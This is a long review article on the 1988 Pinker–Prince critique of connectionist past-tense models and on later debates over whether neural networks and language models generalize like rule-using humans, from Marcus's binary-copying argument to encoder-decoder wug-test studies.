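# The Pinker–Prince critique of 1988 and later debates over what deep learning can do

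## What Pinker and Prince argued in 1988

The Pinker–Prince critique, *On Language and Connectionism*, is a 120-page article published in the journal *Cognition* in 1988. It examines a small neural network that learned to form the past tenses of English verbs. Steven Pinker, then a psychologist at MIT, and Alan Prince, then a linguist at Brandeis University, concluded that the network failed at its task and was a poor model of how children learn, and that the facts of language still pointed to mental rules operating on symbols. Their target was connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple units whose connection strengths change with learning. Twenty-five years after the network appeared, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that it was not clear who had "won" the dispute.

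### The network

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding *-ed*. About 180 are irregular, such as *sing* (*sang*), *go* (*went*) and *hit* (*hit*). The last sound of a regular verb determines whether the ending is pronounced as a *t* (*walked*), a *d* (*jogged*) or an extra syllable (*sweated*).

Children learn the past tense in a well-documented sequence. Early on they say *brought* and *broke* correctly. Later they also say *bringed* and *breaked*, errors known as overregularization, which the correct forms replace only gradually. Adults do not say *bringed*, so children cannot be copying it. Children will also supply a past tense for an invented verb such as *jick*. The standard explanation was that children had found a rule, "add *-ed* to the verb", and were applying it too widely.

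*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) offered another explanation. It described a network that produced both *looked* and *went* without a rule or a list of exceptions. The network was a pattern associator, with one layer of input units for the verb, one layer of output units for the past tense, and a connection from every input unit to every output unit.

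Such a network takes in an unordered set of properties, but a word is an ordered string of sounds. Rumelhart and McClelland got around this by coding each word as the set of three-sound sequences it contains. *Strip* becomes #st, str, tri, rip and ip#, where # marks the edge of the word. Each triple is a single on/off property. The network doesn't record which triple came first, or that str and tri have sounds in common. With 35 sounds there are 35³ + 2 × 35² = 45,325 possible triples, and connecting them all would take over two billion connections. So the final version used triples of phonetic features, such as "voiced" or "vowel", instead of sounds. This reduced each layer to 460 units and the number of connections to 211,600. The coding also deliberately switched on some slightly wrong triples for every word, to help the network apply what it learned from one verb to similar ones.

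To decide whether output unit *i* turns on, the network adds up the weights from all active input units, subtracts the unit's threshold, and converts the result into a probability:

P(unit *i* turns on) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ − θᵢ) / T))

Here aⱼ is 1 if input unit *j* is on and 0 if it is off, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from *j* to *i*, θᵢ is the threshold, and T sets how random the decision is. All weights start at zero, and learning corrects errors one output unit at a time. If a unit stayed off when it should have been on for the correct past tense, the procedure slightly raises the weights from the active input units and slightly lowers the threshold. If the unit came on when it should have stayed off, the procedure does the opposite.

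The full list had 506 verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very frequent verbs, eight of them irregular, presenting each one ten times. They then added 410 more and ran the network through all 420 another 190 times, about 80,000 trials. They kept the remaining 86 for testing. During training, the network overregularized irregular verbs that it had earlier got right. By the end, a single set of weights mapped *look* to *looked*, *sing* to *sang* and *go* to *went*. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child can learn the past tense without working out any rules, or even realizing that rules exist.

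### Words, variables and binding

The critique's abstract lists eight conclusions, several of which overlap. They amount to three independent arguments: the network cannot represent words and general rules, it does not learn as children do, and it gives no reason to discard rules.

Some failures come straight from the coding. Oykangand, an Australian language, has a word *algal*, "straight", and a word *algalgal*, "ramrod straight". (A web manuscript of the article spells them *albal* and *albalbal*; the argument is the same.) Their triples, in order, are:

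- *algal*: #al, alg, lga, gal, al#
- *algalgal*: #al, alg, lga, gal, alg, lga, gal, al#

The longer word repeats three triples, but a unit is either on or off, so the repeats have no effect. Both words therefore switch on the same five units, and no amount of training could give them different outputs. This is a flaw in one coding scheme, and Rumelhart and McClelland had claimed only that it was sufficient for the 500 or so most frequent English verbs.

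The complaint about variables would still apply if the network coded words better. A variable is a placeholder that can stand for any member of a class, like "stem" in the rule "add *-d* to the stem", which applies whatever the stem's sounds are. The network has no unit or group of units that stands for "stem" in general. To turn *kill* into *killed*, it must replace the triple il# with ild and ld#, and it must learn this from verbs that share those features. Pinker and Prince point to reduplication, in which hundreds of languages copy all or part of a word to make a new form. A network of this kind can memorize many particular copies, but it can't learn "copy the stem" as an instruction that covers stems unlike any in training. Gary Marcus, Pinker's former student, later built much of his case against neural networks on this argument.

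Secondary accounts often quote a success rate of 67% without saying what it measures. In Pinker and Prince's article, it is the share of 72 new regular verbs for which the network gave at least one correct response. It does not measure accuracy on irregular verbs or on the verbs in the training set. Any candidate past tense whose strength passed 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, counted as a response, so the rate depends on where Rumelhart and McClelland set the threshold. The network gave no correct response for the other 24 verbs, or 33%. For six of these (*jump*, *pump*, *soak*, *warm*, *trail*, *glare*), nothing passed the threshold, and for the other 18 only wrong forms did, including *membled* for *mailed* and *toureder* for *toured*. Pinker and Prince set aside four errors of a kind people might make and put the rate of serious failure at 20 in 72, or 28%.

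The model did badly on the very verbs that a rule handles easily, and later networks do far better on them. The cause is less certain. Pinker and Prince blame the model's lack of a variable, but they also say that the reasons for particular failures are hard to reconstruct. The coding they had just criticized could explain some of them.

A related problem is binding, which means keeping track of which features belong to which thing. *Ring* and *wring* sound alike but have the past tenses *rang* and *wrung*. Since the input consists only of sounds, the network must treat them as one verb. It will also get *flied out* wrong, which baseball fans say instead of *flew out* because the verb comes from the noun *fly*. Adding features of meaning would separate such pairs, but then verbs with similar meanings should tend to have similar past tenses, and *hit/hit*, *strike/struck* and *slap/slapped*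 do not. Pinker and Prince thought the relevant difference was just that *ring* and *wring* are different words, which a bundle of features does not encode. Binding also fails in the output, because the network works out several competing changes at once and can merge pieces of them, as when it gives *slept* for the past tense of *slip*.

### Children's errors, and rules no language has

The network's most striking success was reproducing the overregularization stage, which Pinker and Prince traced to the training schedule. In the first phase, 20% of the verbs were regular. Performance on irregular verbs began to fall exactly when the other 410 verbs were added, raising the regular share to 80%. If children go through the stage for the same reason, the share of regular verbs in their vocabularies should jump similarly.

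Pinker and Prince counted verbs in speech samples from three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, at five stages of development. The share of verbs that were regular stayed around half throughout. Adam's share rose from 43% to 55% in the stage when he began to overregularize, while Eve's fell from 51% to 45% when she did. A sample of three children is too small to rule out a modest shift, but the network depended on a very large one, which does not appear in the data.

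Pinker and Prince also examined children's errors such as *ated*. In the network, these arise as blends of *ate* and *eated*. They argued that the child has instead mistaken *ate* for the basic form of the verb and added *-ed* to it. Their evidence is fairly strong. Children also say *wenting*, which no mixture of past-tense patterns could produce, and in an experiment by the psychologist Stan Kuczaj, the *ated* errors almost disappeared when children heard the correct basic form first.

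Pinker and Prince conclude that two further patterns favor neither the network nor a rule-based account. One is that children overregularize some families of irregular verbs more than others. The network's ranking of the families correlated with the children's at 0.77 early in its overregularization phase, then at 0.31 and 0.14 in the next two intervals. Counting how many verbs in the training list showed each vowel change gave a correlation of 0.71, and a learner that formed rules could use those counts just as well.

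The network can also learn patterns that people may be unable to learn. To reverse every word, so that *pit* becomes *tip*, it only needs each triple ABC to switch on CBA. With all weights starting at zero, this is exactly as easy to learn as leaving the word unchanged. No known language marks anything by reversing words. Pinker and Prince infer that people cannot mentally represent such a pattern, which is a presumption, though a natural one. They conclude that a learner without such limits is not a model of a human being.

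### When a network counts as following a rule

Pinker and Prince thought rules would be necessary even if the network had done better, because linguists use rules for more than extending a pattern to new words. Rules also break a complicated pattern into simpler parts. A single rule about neighbouring consonants covers the choice between the sounds *t* and *d* in *walked* and *jogged*, and between *s* and *z* in *hawks* and *dogs*, *hits* and *sheds*, and *Pat's* and *Fred's*. A network trained only on the past tense would learn this pattern separately from the networks for plurals and possessives, and it would be a coincidence that they all learned the same one.

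Pinker and Prince conceded that pattern associators are good at capturing the resemblances among irregular verbs. These verbs come in families with similar sounds, like *blow*, *grow* and *throw*, and membership is unpredictable (*glow* is regular), which suggests that speakers memorize them. The regular ending has no such families and applies by default.

Pinker and Prince distinguish three views of how networks relate to rules. On the implementational view, networks are the hardware on which rules run, and the rules describe the mind as literally as a program describes the computer running it. In eliminative connectionism, networks replace rules, which are at best rough summaries of what the network does. Pinker and Prince call the view between these two revisionist-symbol-processing connectionism. On this view, the mind does manipulate symbols, but the way networks operate leads to symbols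 and operations quite unlike those in existing theories. They put Rumelhart and McClelland's network mostly in this middle category. Its feature triples, and the replacement of some triples by others, amount to an unorthodox linguistic theory, even though Rumelhart and McClelland drew the eliminative conclusion from it.

Pinker and Prince propose telling the cases apart by asking why the network has the structure it has. If general principles about units and connections explain the structure without reference to language, the rules are a by-product, but if only a theory of rules explains it, the network implements those rules. One of their examples is the blurring of triples, which changed the outer sounds of a triple but never the middle one. That choice makes sense if phonology depends on individual sounds and their immediate neighbours, but nothing about networks in general would suggest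 it.

This test works well for features that a designer puts in by hand, but it is much less clear what it shows about a network that acquires a rule-like organization through training.

### More layers

By 1988 researchers were already using back-propagation, a procedure that passes error signals backwards through the layers, to train networks with "hidden" units between input and output. Such networks can compute functions that a two-layer network cannot. Pinker and Prince had three replies to the suggestion that more layers would solve the problem.

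Pinker and Prince began with the burden of proof. Rumelhart and McClelland had based sweeping claims about language on the success of an existing model. If that model failed, Pinker and Prince argued, the claims lost their support, and the possibility that someone might build a better model could not restore it.

They also argued that a successful multilayer network might merely implement rules. Researchers had known since 1943 that networks of neuron-like units can act as logic gates, so a rule system could certainly run on one. They accepted that a network might succeed in some other way, for instance with intermediate layers that nobody could interpret, but saw no reason yet to expect it.

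Their remaining reply addressed the radical claim that a network could organize itself using only a simple learning procedure and the statistics of its input. Back-propagation had worked on small problems such as adding two-digit numbers, but it could settle on wrong solutions, and its success depended on details like the starting weights and the number of hidden units. Pinker and Prince said there was no reason to predict that it would either succeed or fail on the past tense.

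The replies about missing models and uncertain learning described the state of the field in 1988, so better networks could overturn them. But a network's success would not by itself count against the reply about implementation. To test that reply, one would have to examine how the network works internally.

### What they did not claim

Pinker and Prince write in their conclusion that the problems they raise "do not demonstrate that interesting PDP models of language are impossible in principle" (PDP, for parallel distributed processing, was the usual name for connectionism at the time), but this caveat is easy to miss. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, described himself as a sceptic about connectionism's achievements and an agnostic about its future. In *Pinker & Prince on Rules & Learning*, a message he posted to online discussion groups on 24 August, Harnad (1988) objected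 that the failure of one network shows nothing about what networks can do in principle. He asked whether the English past tense is unlearnable; if it is learnable, whether it is unlearnable by networks; and, if networks can learn it but only by acquiring something describable as a rule, what is wrong with that.

Pinker and Prince (1988) posted two replies on 1 September, *Pinker & Prince Reply (short version)* and a longer letter. They answered that the past tense is of course learnable and that some networks may well learn it. They saw nothing wrong with a network that learns a rule, but said that the rule would then explain the network's behaviour. Their conclusions were about pattern associators that use distributed phonological representations, which are networks that link patterns of sound features in a verb to patterns of sound features in its past tense. They predicted that other networks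 of this type would fail on the regular ending in the same ways.

Pinker and Prince reported that D. M. Egedi and R. W. Sproat of AT&T Bell Laboratories had built a network with three layers, trained by back-propagation. It coded sounds by their position in the word and used a different method to read the output. According to Pinker and Prince, its successes and failures were "virtually identical" to those of the 1986 model. This is useful evidence that the earlier model's problems did not come only from coding sounds as triples or lacking hidden units, but it is a single network, and Harnad asked how many attempts had been made.

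In his answer to Pinker and Prince, Harnad wrote that he had reread their 1988 article and still found it ambiguous. It says that the problems are not problems of principle, but also that the abstract representations language needs "cannot be learned in any obvious way". It considers whether more powerful networks might succeed, but on the same page it rules out anything that can learn every possible correlation as a model of human beings. The complaint seems fair. A sentence in the introduction, which Harnad did not quote, is even stronger. It calls many of the network's shortcomings "irremediable; or if remediable, only by copying tenets of the maligned symbolic theory". A reader could reasonably have taken that as a verdict on neural networks in general.

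Harnad also found the gap in the test for implementing a rule. In their letter, Pinker and Prince had discussed a network that someone wires up to do what a rule does. Harnad asked what would follow if the network were trained to do it instead. He called building a rule in "theft" and learning it from data "honest toil". He thought this might turn out to be the real difference between the two approaches, since both might end up with rules but only one would have had to learn them.

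The same issue of *Cognition* included a more general attack, "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture", by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They argued from what they called systematicity: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is expected if thoughts, like sentences, are built from reusable parts, because both thoughts combine the same parts in the same way. In a network without such parts, they argued, one ability could exist without the other, and nothing would explain why people always have both. The argument did not depend on data about verbs or children, or on how any particular network was built or trained, so a better model of the past tense would not answer it. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be given structured representations, but said it would then merely implement a symbolic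 system.

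## Variables and generalization beyond the training examples

Gary Marcus studied children's past-tense errors with Pinker at MIT. He then took the complaint about variables out of the past-tense dispute and made it a general argument about how neural networks learn. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, set the argument out with simulations, and his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) placed it in a wider theory of how brains might handle symbols. In outline:

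1. People can extend some relationships to any item at all, including items unlike those they learned from.
2. This takes operations over variables, such as "copy x".
3. Standard networks trained by back-propagation cannot acquire such operations, because they adjust the connections to each output unit separately.
4. These networks therefore fail on items outside the range of their training, unless somebody builds variables in.

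The relationships Marcus had in mind hold for every member of a class and give each input its own output. If a Mr. Bfltspk has a child, people who have never heard the name will guess that the child is also called Bfltspk. Remembering earlier answers doesn't help, because the right answer is new.

An input is "outside the range of training" if it lies outside what Marcus calls the training space, which contains every input that can be built from feature values that appeared in training. Suppose a network has one unit for each color and each shape, and is trained on red squares and blue circles. A red circle is new but lies inside the training space. A green circle lies outside it because the unit for green was never on during training. Marcus accepted that networks often generalize well inside the space.

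### Copying binary numbers

Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, the third chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, illustrates the problem with four training examples and a test:

| Input | Output |
| --- | --- |
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

Most people answer 1111, though Marcus's evidence for this was informal: he asked people. A network with one unit per digit generally answers 1110.

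The reason lies in the learning rule. Back-propagation changes the weight of the connection from unit *a* to output unit *j* by

Δw = η × (tⱼ − oⱼ) × oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) × xₐ

where xₐ is the activity of unit *a*, oⱼ is what the output unit produced, tⱼ is what it should have produced, and η is the learning rate. Nothing in the equation refers to any other output unit. The fourth output unit had a target of 0 in every example, so its weights move towards always producing 0. The other three units are meanwhile learning to match their inputs, but that has no effect on the fourth. The connections leaving the fourth input unit never change at all, because xₐ is always 0 there. A hidden layer lets the output units influence one another indirectly, but each of them still has to learn for itself what to do with the hidden units' activity.

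In the 1998 simulations, Marcus trained a network with ten hidden units to copy ten-digit binary numbers. It copied them correctly after training on all 1,024, but when it was trained only on even numbers, its answers for odd numbers ended in 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference. Marcus also trained a network to copy every number, so that it had seen 1 as a last digit, and then taught it to reverse the digits of even numbers. It still failed to reverse odd ones.

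Marcus considered 1110 a reasonable induction from the data, since no training example ended in 1, but he pointed out that people make a different one. He also accepted that networks can copy. Each input unit can be wired to its own output unit, or a single input unit whose activity represents the whole number can be connected to a single output unit with a weight of 1. He regarded both as ways of implementing a variable. His claim was about what back-propagation will find from limited examples, and it is correct for networks with the kind of input code used in the 1110 example.

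### The infant experiment

Adults might solve the copying puzzle by conscious reasoning, which many connectionists were willing to attribute to rules. Marcus and three colleagues therefore tested seven-month-old infants, in a study published in *Science* in 1999. For two minutes each infant heard three-syllable "sentences" with one pattern, either ABA (*ga na ga*, *li ti li*) or ABB. The infants then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables. Half of these sentences followed the familiar pattern and half followed the other one. The experimenters measured how long the infants looked at lights flashing beside the loudspeakers.

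In the first experiment, 15 of the 16 infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar. The average looking times were about 9 seconds for the unfamiliar pattern and 6.3 seconds for the familiar one. In a further experiment, infants also told AAB from ABB. Both patterns contain an immediate repetition, so the infants could not have been listening only for whether a syllable came twice in a row.

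This is good evidence that infants pick up something more abstract than particular syllables, but weaker evidence that they have an unrestricted rule, since the new syllables were still ordinary speech sounds. Marcus himself says that how far people generalize has to be tested in each domain. In one study he cites, people learned to correct for altered feedback when pointing at a target, and the correction faded as they pointed further from where they had practised.

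### Learning "same" without a built-in variable

Connectionists soon built networks that learned parts of the infant task, but the two sides disagreed about what would count as learning the abstract pattern. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) returned to this question in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, under the strict requirement that no test item appear anywhere in training.

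Geiger and colleagues agree with Marcus about the networks he studied, and give their own mathematical argument for his conclusion. But they attribute the failure to how the inputs were coded. If each object, or each property, has its own unit, a new object may depend on a unit whose connections training never adjusted. They instead represented each object by a list of numbers, either random or learned in an earlier task. Every object then uses all the input units, so a new object uses connections that training has already adjusted. With such codes, ordinary networks learned to judge whether two unseen objects were the same. A network trained only on that judgement could also compare two pairs and decide whether both showed the same relation.

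Judging "same" or "different" has only two possible answers, so it is easier than learning the relationships in Marcus's argument, where every new input needs a new output. The ABA task is closer to those relationships. Geiger and colleagues gave their network an unseen item, and it had to produce a different item and then the original again. The network learned this from correct examples alone, but the researchers had to modify the usual design because a standard language model cannot output an item missing from its vocabulary.

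Marcus had anticipated part of this reply in 1998, when he wrote that if a network succeeded only because somebody had chosen its input code very carefully, the success should be credited to the code. His objection is strong against codes designed for the task, but much weaker against random numbers, which contain no information about which objects are the same. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) also traces success or failure at such tasks to the input code and the training procedure. The third step of Marcus's argument therefore holds for a narrower class of networks than "neural networks trained by back-propagation".

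Geiger and colleagues also question whether generalizing to new items shows that a learner uses variables. Bees can learn to match identical items after a few trials. If success at "same" proves that a creature manipulates symbols, then bees do, and the theory no longer explains why preschool children and most great apes find some versions of the task so hard. Pigeons, crows and baboons also extend "same" to new items, but how well they do depends on how varied their training was, and learning can take them thousands of trials. That looks more like a network learning gradually than an animal suddenly acquiring a rule.

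Related work tested whether networks could recombine familiar words. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands such as "jump twice and walk left" that a network must translate into sequences of actions. Their networks translated more than 99% of the test commands correctly when those commands were a random sample. In another test, the training commands included *jump* only on its own but used other verbs in compounds such as *walk twice*. The networks then translated about 1% of the compound *jump* commands correctly. This failure was more troubling than the copying example because every word in the test commands had appeared in training.

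Lake and Baroni largely solved the problem in 2023, with a network that had no symbolic component. They trained it on many small artificial languages, changing the meanings of the words each time, so that it had to work out the meanings from a few examples and combine them. Its error rate on the *jump* test was below 1%, and on a similar task with invented words it performed about as well as adults and made some of the same errors. It still failed when the correct output was longer than any in its training, so it had not learned a rule that works at any length.

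### From GPT-2 to the Arizona State study

By 2019 Marcus was making a similar case against GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI, arguing that deep learning has no direct way to build a sentence's meaning from its parts. *The Algebraic Mind* gives reasons to doubt this. Its question was whether a network carries out operations over variables, even if it doesn't look symbolic. GPT-2 wrote long, grammatical sentences that no network in 2001 could have come close to producing. Either it had acquired something that functions as variables, or a great deal of language is possible without them, and in both cases some step of the original argument needs revising.

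GPT-2 also differs from the copying network in being a transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying a word in one place carries over to other places. Whether that amounts to building in variables depends on what happens inside such networks.

*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus's broadest attack on the field, lists ten limitations, including the need for large amounts of data and poor performance on cases unlike the training examples. He later told Leah Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that his odd-number result showed that networks interpolate well between known cases but extrapolate poorly beyond them. He said that large language models still have this weakness.

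In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, Marcus wrote in a newsletter post, *GPT-5*, that a study from Arizona State University fully vindicated him. He said it had found the weakness he had described in 1998 "even in the latest, greatest models". The study, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025), concerns chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

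Zhao and colleagues trained their own models from scratch on strings of four letters instead of testing the latest models. Their standard model used GPT-2's design but had only 4 layers and 32 dimensions, compared with 12 layers and 768 dimensions in the smallest GPT-2 that OpenAI released. It learned two operations: moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns ABCD into NOPQ, and moving the last letter to the front, which turns ABCD into DABC. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote out the intermediate step as well as the answer.

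When the test used the same pair of operations as the training, every response was correct. When the model was trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, 0.01% of responses were correct. Its training had included both operations in the fourth pair, and it wrote the intermediate steps correctly, but it nearly always gave the wrong answer. A model trained on strings of four letters got no string of three or five letters right. Further training on about 0.015% of the unseen data was enough for the model to begin handling the new operations.

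Zhao and colleagues repeated the further-training experiment with models of other sizes, again trained from scratch, and got similar results. They write that their findings extend to large pre-trained models, but they report no experiment on one in the August 2025 version, which Marcus was discussing. Their only example from a commercial system in that version is a self-contradictory answer about leap years by Google's Gemini.

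The study supports part of Marcus's argument. A transformer is not guaranteed to recombine two operations it has learned, even when it writes out its steps, so the newer design alone did not remove the 1998 problem. But a model trained only on two operations on short strings is a poor guide to one trained on a large share of the world's text and code, which would include much of what the small model's training data lacked.

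### Mathematics and easy questions in 2026

Marcus now applies the strong form of his argument to language models, claiming that they break down on problems far enough from their training data. Mathematics is the hardest evidence to reconcile with this claim. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) begins with recent successes, including AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the original Riemann hypothesis, a special case about prime numbers, since 1859, so no model could have found a proof of the generalized version in its training data.

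A defender could reply that a new proof still consists of familiar symbols and familiar kinds of step, so it lies inside the training space as Marcus defined it in 1998. That may well be right, but it makes the argument much less interesting, because being confined to the training space is not much of a limitation if that space contains a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

A better reply is that a mathematician needs only one correct proof. When a model can make many attempts and a checker rejects the bad ones, success shows little about how often the model goes wrong. Marcus also regards such combinations of networks and symbolic tools as support for his view. The proofs are therefore evidence against the strong form as a claim about what AI systems can do, but they are consistent with a weaker claim that networks learn relationships piecemeal, and that success on some cases does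 not guarantee success on others that look just as easy.

*Humanity's First Exam* bears directly on that weaker form. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across variants and repeated attempts. The drop was far larger for the weakest models.

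The weak form predicts this kind of inconsistency, but so do other explanations. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Much of the drop for the best models could therefore come from occasional errors, even if they are able to answer every variant. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions partly for how surprising a failure would be, so the error rates are probably higher than on a random set of easy questions.

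More importantly, errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helps far less with perception than with text and symbols. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 questions about images, also finds current models weak at visual tasks that people do easily. Marcus's argument concerns applying a known relationship to a new item, and a model can fail these questions before it reaches that step. For example, a model that miscounts the mugs may understand "without steam" but have misread the picture.

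## Whether modern networks learn language as people do

Pinker and Prince also argued that the 1986 network did not learn as children do, and better performance alone would not show that a later network does. A model can inflect more verbs correctly than any child and still be a poor model of children if its mistakes differ from theirs. Someone who had never heard the past tense of *throw* would probably say *throwed*, so a network that guesses *threw* is more accurate but less like a person.

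### What people do with invented verbs

In a wug test, people inflect invented words, so they cannot be repeating forms they have heard. *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* (Prasada and Pinker, 1993) used 60 such verbs. Half ranged from verbs that closely resemble existing irregulars, such as *spling* (compare *fling* and *cling*), to verbs that resemble none, such as *nist*. The other half ranged from *plip*, which rhymes with 18 common regular verbs, to *ploamph*, which breaks the rules of English sound structure. If people extend the regular ending by analogy with verbs they know, they should have trouble inflecting *ploamph*.

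In a test of 24 adults, resemblance to existing verbs had very little effect on how often they gave made-up verbs a regular past tense. They produced regular forms for an average of 9.5 out of 10 verbs like *plip* and 8.9 out of 10 odd-sounding verbs like *ploamph*, a difference that was not statistically significant. Irregular forms did depend on resemblance, falling from 5.9 out of 10 for verbs like *spling* to 3.7 for verbs like *nist*. The 1986 network rarely produced a correct regular form for the odd-sounding verbs.

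Prasada and Pinker also asked people to rate past tenses on a seven-point scale, and these results are harder to interpret. People rated forms like *ploamphed* lower than forms like *plipped*. But they disliked *ploamph* itself even more, and once Prasada and Pinker allowed for this, the ratings showed no effect of resemblance to existing verbs.

The debate over the past tense came up again in 2002, when *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published two opposing articles. Pinker and the neuroscientist Michael Ullman argued that people use both a memory for irregular forms, which links similar words much as a pattern associator does, and a rule that adds *-ed* whenever memory supplies no form. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, argued that a single network-like mechanism handles regular and irregular verbs and responds to sound and meaning in both cases.

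McClelland and Patterson suspected that the correction had removed a real effect. They cited a study by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that used only invented verbs that sounded acceptable. People gave regular past tenses higher ratings when the verb resembled a group that is always regular, such as the 300 or more verbs ending in sounds like those of *rush* and *laugh*. This is better evidence than the corrected ratings, and it counts against a rule that ignores sound completely. It is weaker evidence against the theory Pinker and Ullman held, which allowed people to store some regular forms as well. But their theory still predicts that people can inflect a verb that has no similar-sounding neighbours.

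Meaning also seems to affect how people form the past tense. In experiments by Michael Ramscar, people tended to say *frank* as the past tense of the invented verb *frink* when the context suggested drinking, but were more likely to say *frinked* when it suggested blinking.

The two sides also disagreed about how suddenly children acquire the ending. Marcus, Pinker and others had reported that within three months one child, Adam, went from never using it where it was required to always using it. In a reanalysis that McClelland and Patterson cite, James Hoeffner pointed out that the same records also show a rise from 24% to 44% over six months, and that the 100% figure came from only eight observations.

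The evidence from brain damage was more evenly balanced. One patient with damage near the front of the left hemisphere produced 69% of irregular past tenses correctly but 20% of regular ones, while other patients had more trouble with irregulars. Pinker and Ullman took this as evidence for two systems. McClelland and Patterson replied that the regular forms in that test ended in longer consonant clusters (2.0 consonants on average, against 1.2), which could make them harder for someone with a speech impairment. Connectionists attributed greater trouble with irregulars to loss of word meanings, but Pinker and Ullman cited a patient who had this trouble even though he still understood words.

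### A network that learns the past tense

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, revisited the debate using an encoder-decoder, a design from machine translation. One part of the network reads the verb one sound at a time, and another produces the past tense one sound at a time, using information from any part of the verb. This design preserves the order of the sounds and works for words of any length, so *algal* and *algalgal* no longer have the same representation.

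The data were 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular. Kirov and Cotterell trained the network on a random 80% and set aside 10% for a final test. They compared it with a program by Albright and Hayes that builds rules from the changes that similar verbs share. The last two rows of the table show rank correlations with people's answers in a wug test. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and the people ranked the forms identically.

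| | Network | Rule learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular verbs seen in training | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| New regular verbs | 98.9% | 100% |
| Irregular verbs seen in training | 97.6% | 0% |
| New irregular verbs | 28.6% | 0% |
| Match with people, regular forms | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Match with people, irregular forms | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The 98.9% figure is the one to compare with the 1986 network's 67%, since both measure success on new regular verbs. By this measure the old problem is gone, although the rule learner still does slightly better. The rule learner never ranked an irregular form first, even for verbs in its training data.

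A person would also treat an unfamiliar verb as regular, so the network's 28.6% accuracy on new irregular verbs is mostly not a failure. The figure also rests on only about 17 verbs. The five that the network got right included *retold*, *partook* and *withdrew*, whose basic verbs were in the training data, and *slung*, which resembles *flung*.

Kirov and Cotterell also answered the objection that separate networks for the past tense and other endings would each have to learn the same sound patterns. They trained a single encoder-decoder on four verb forms together, and it learned the past tense faster than a network trained only on the past tense.

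The evidence that the network learned as people do was weaker from the start. The network produced no blends like *ated*, and all its errors on new irregulars were overregularizations such as *throwed*, as one would expect of a child. But it also turned *thin* into *thun* and *drawl* into *drooled*, and children rarely make regular verbs irregular. Its accuracy on irregular verbs did not follow an overall U-shaped curve, in which they are right at first, then wrong, then right again. It did switch back and forth on individual verbs during training, for example between *clinged* and *clung*. Kirov and Cotterell compared this with similar swings in children's speech, but did not claim that the network was an accurate model of a child.

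Kirov and Cotterell conclude that the criticisms of 1988 "do not extend to all neural models, as Pinker and Prince imply". This overstates what the 1988 article claimed. Pinker and Prince disclaimed any verdict on what networks can do in principle, and an encoder-decoder is not a pattern associator. Kirov and Cotterell's claim is better supported if it refers to the sentence in which Pinker and Prince said that many of the shortcomings could be remedied only by copying symbolic theory, since Kirov and Cotterell's network did remedy several. They chose not to address whether it did so by copying symbolic theory, saying that any system that picks up systematic patterns could be called rule-governed.

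### The same network, trained again

A network's weights start at random values, so training it twice on the same data gives two different models. The two can be almost equally accurate but differ on *rife* and *rofe*. Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater tested this in *Are We There Yet?* (2019) by training Kirov and Cotterell's network many times.

The network's match with people turned out to be unstable. According to Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell had reported 0.48 for regular forms, which is towards the top of that range, and 0.45 for irregular forms, which is above the range. When Corkery and her colleagues pooled the runs, treating each as one participant in an experiment, the network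 fit the human answers less well than the older rule learner did. It also produced irregular forms more often than people did.

This reply does not dispute the accuracy figures, but it removes the evidence that the network resembled people more closely than a rule learner did, which came from a single trained model.

German plurals, which were also debated in the 2002 exchange, are a useful test because no single ending covers most nouns. Kate McCurdy, Goldwater and Adam Lopez found in 2020 that an encoder-decoder gave the ending *-e* to about 80% of invented nouns, while German speakers used it for 45%. The network had learned which ending was most common but used it far more often than people do.

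### Children's data and children's errors

Payne and Kodner (2025) make the broadest recent criticism in *Some innate characteristics of neural network models of morphological inflection*. They accept that accuracy has improved greatly, but argue that three old shortcomings remain: networks generalize poorly when trained on only a few forms of each word, inflect too many regular words as irregular, and do not develop as children do.

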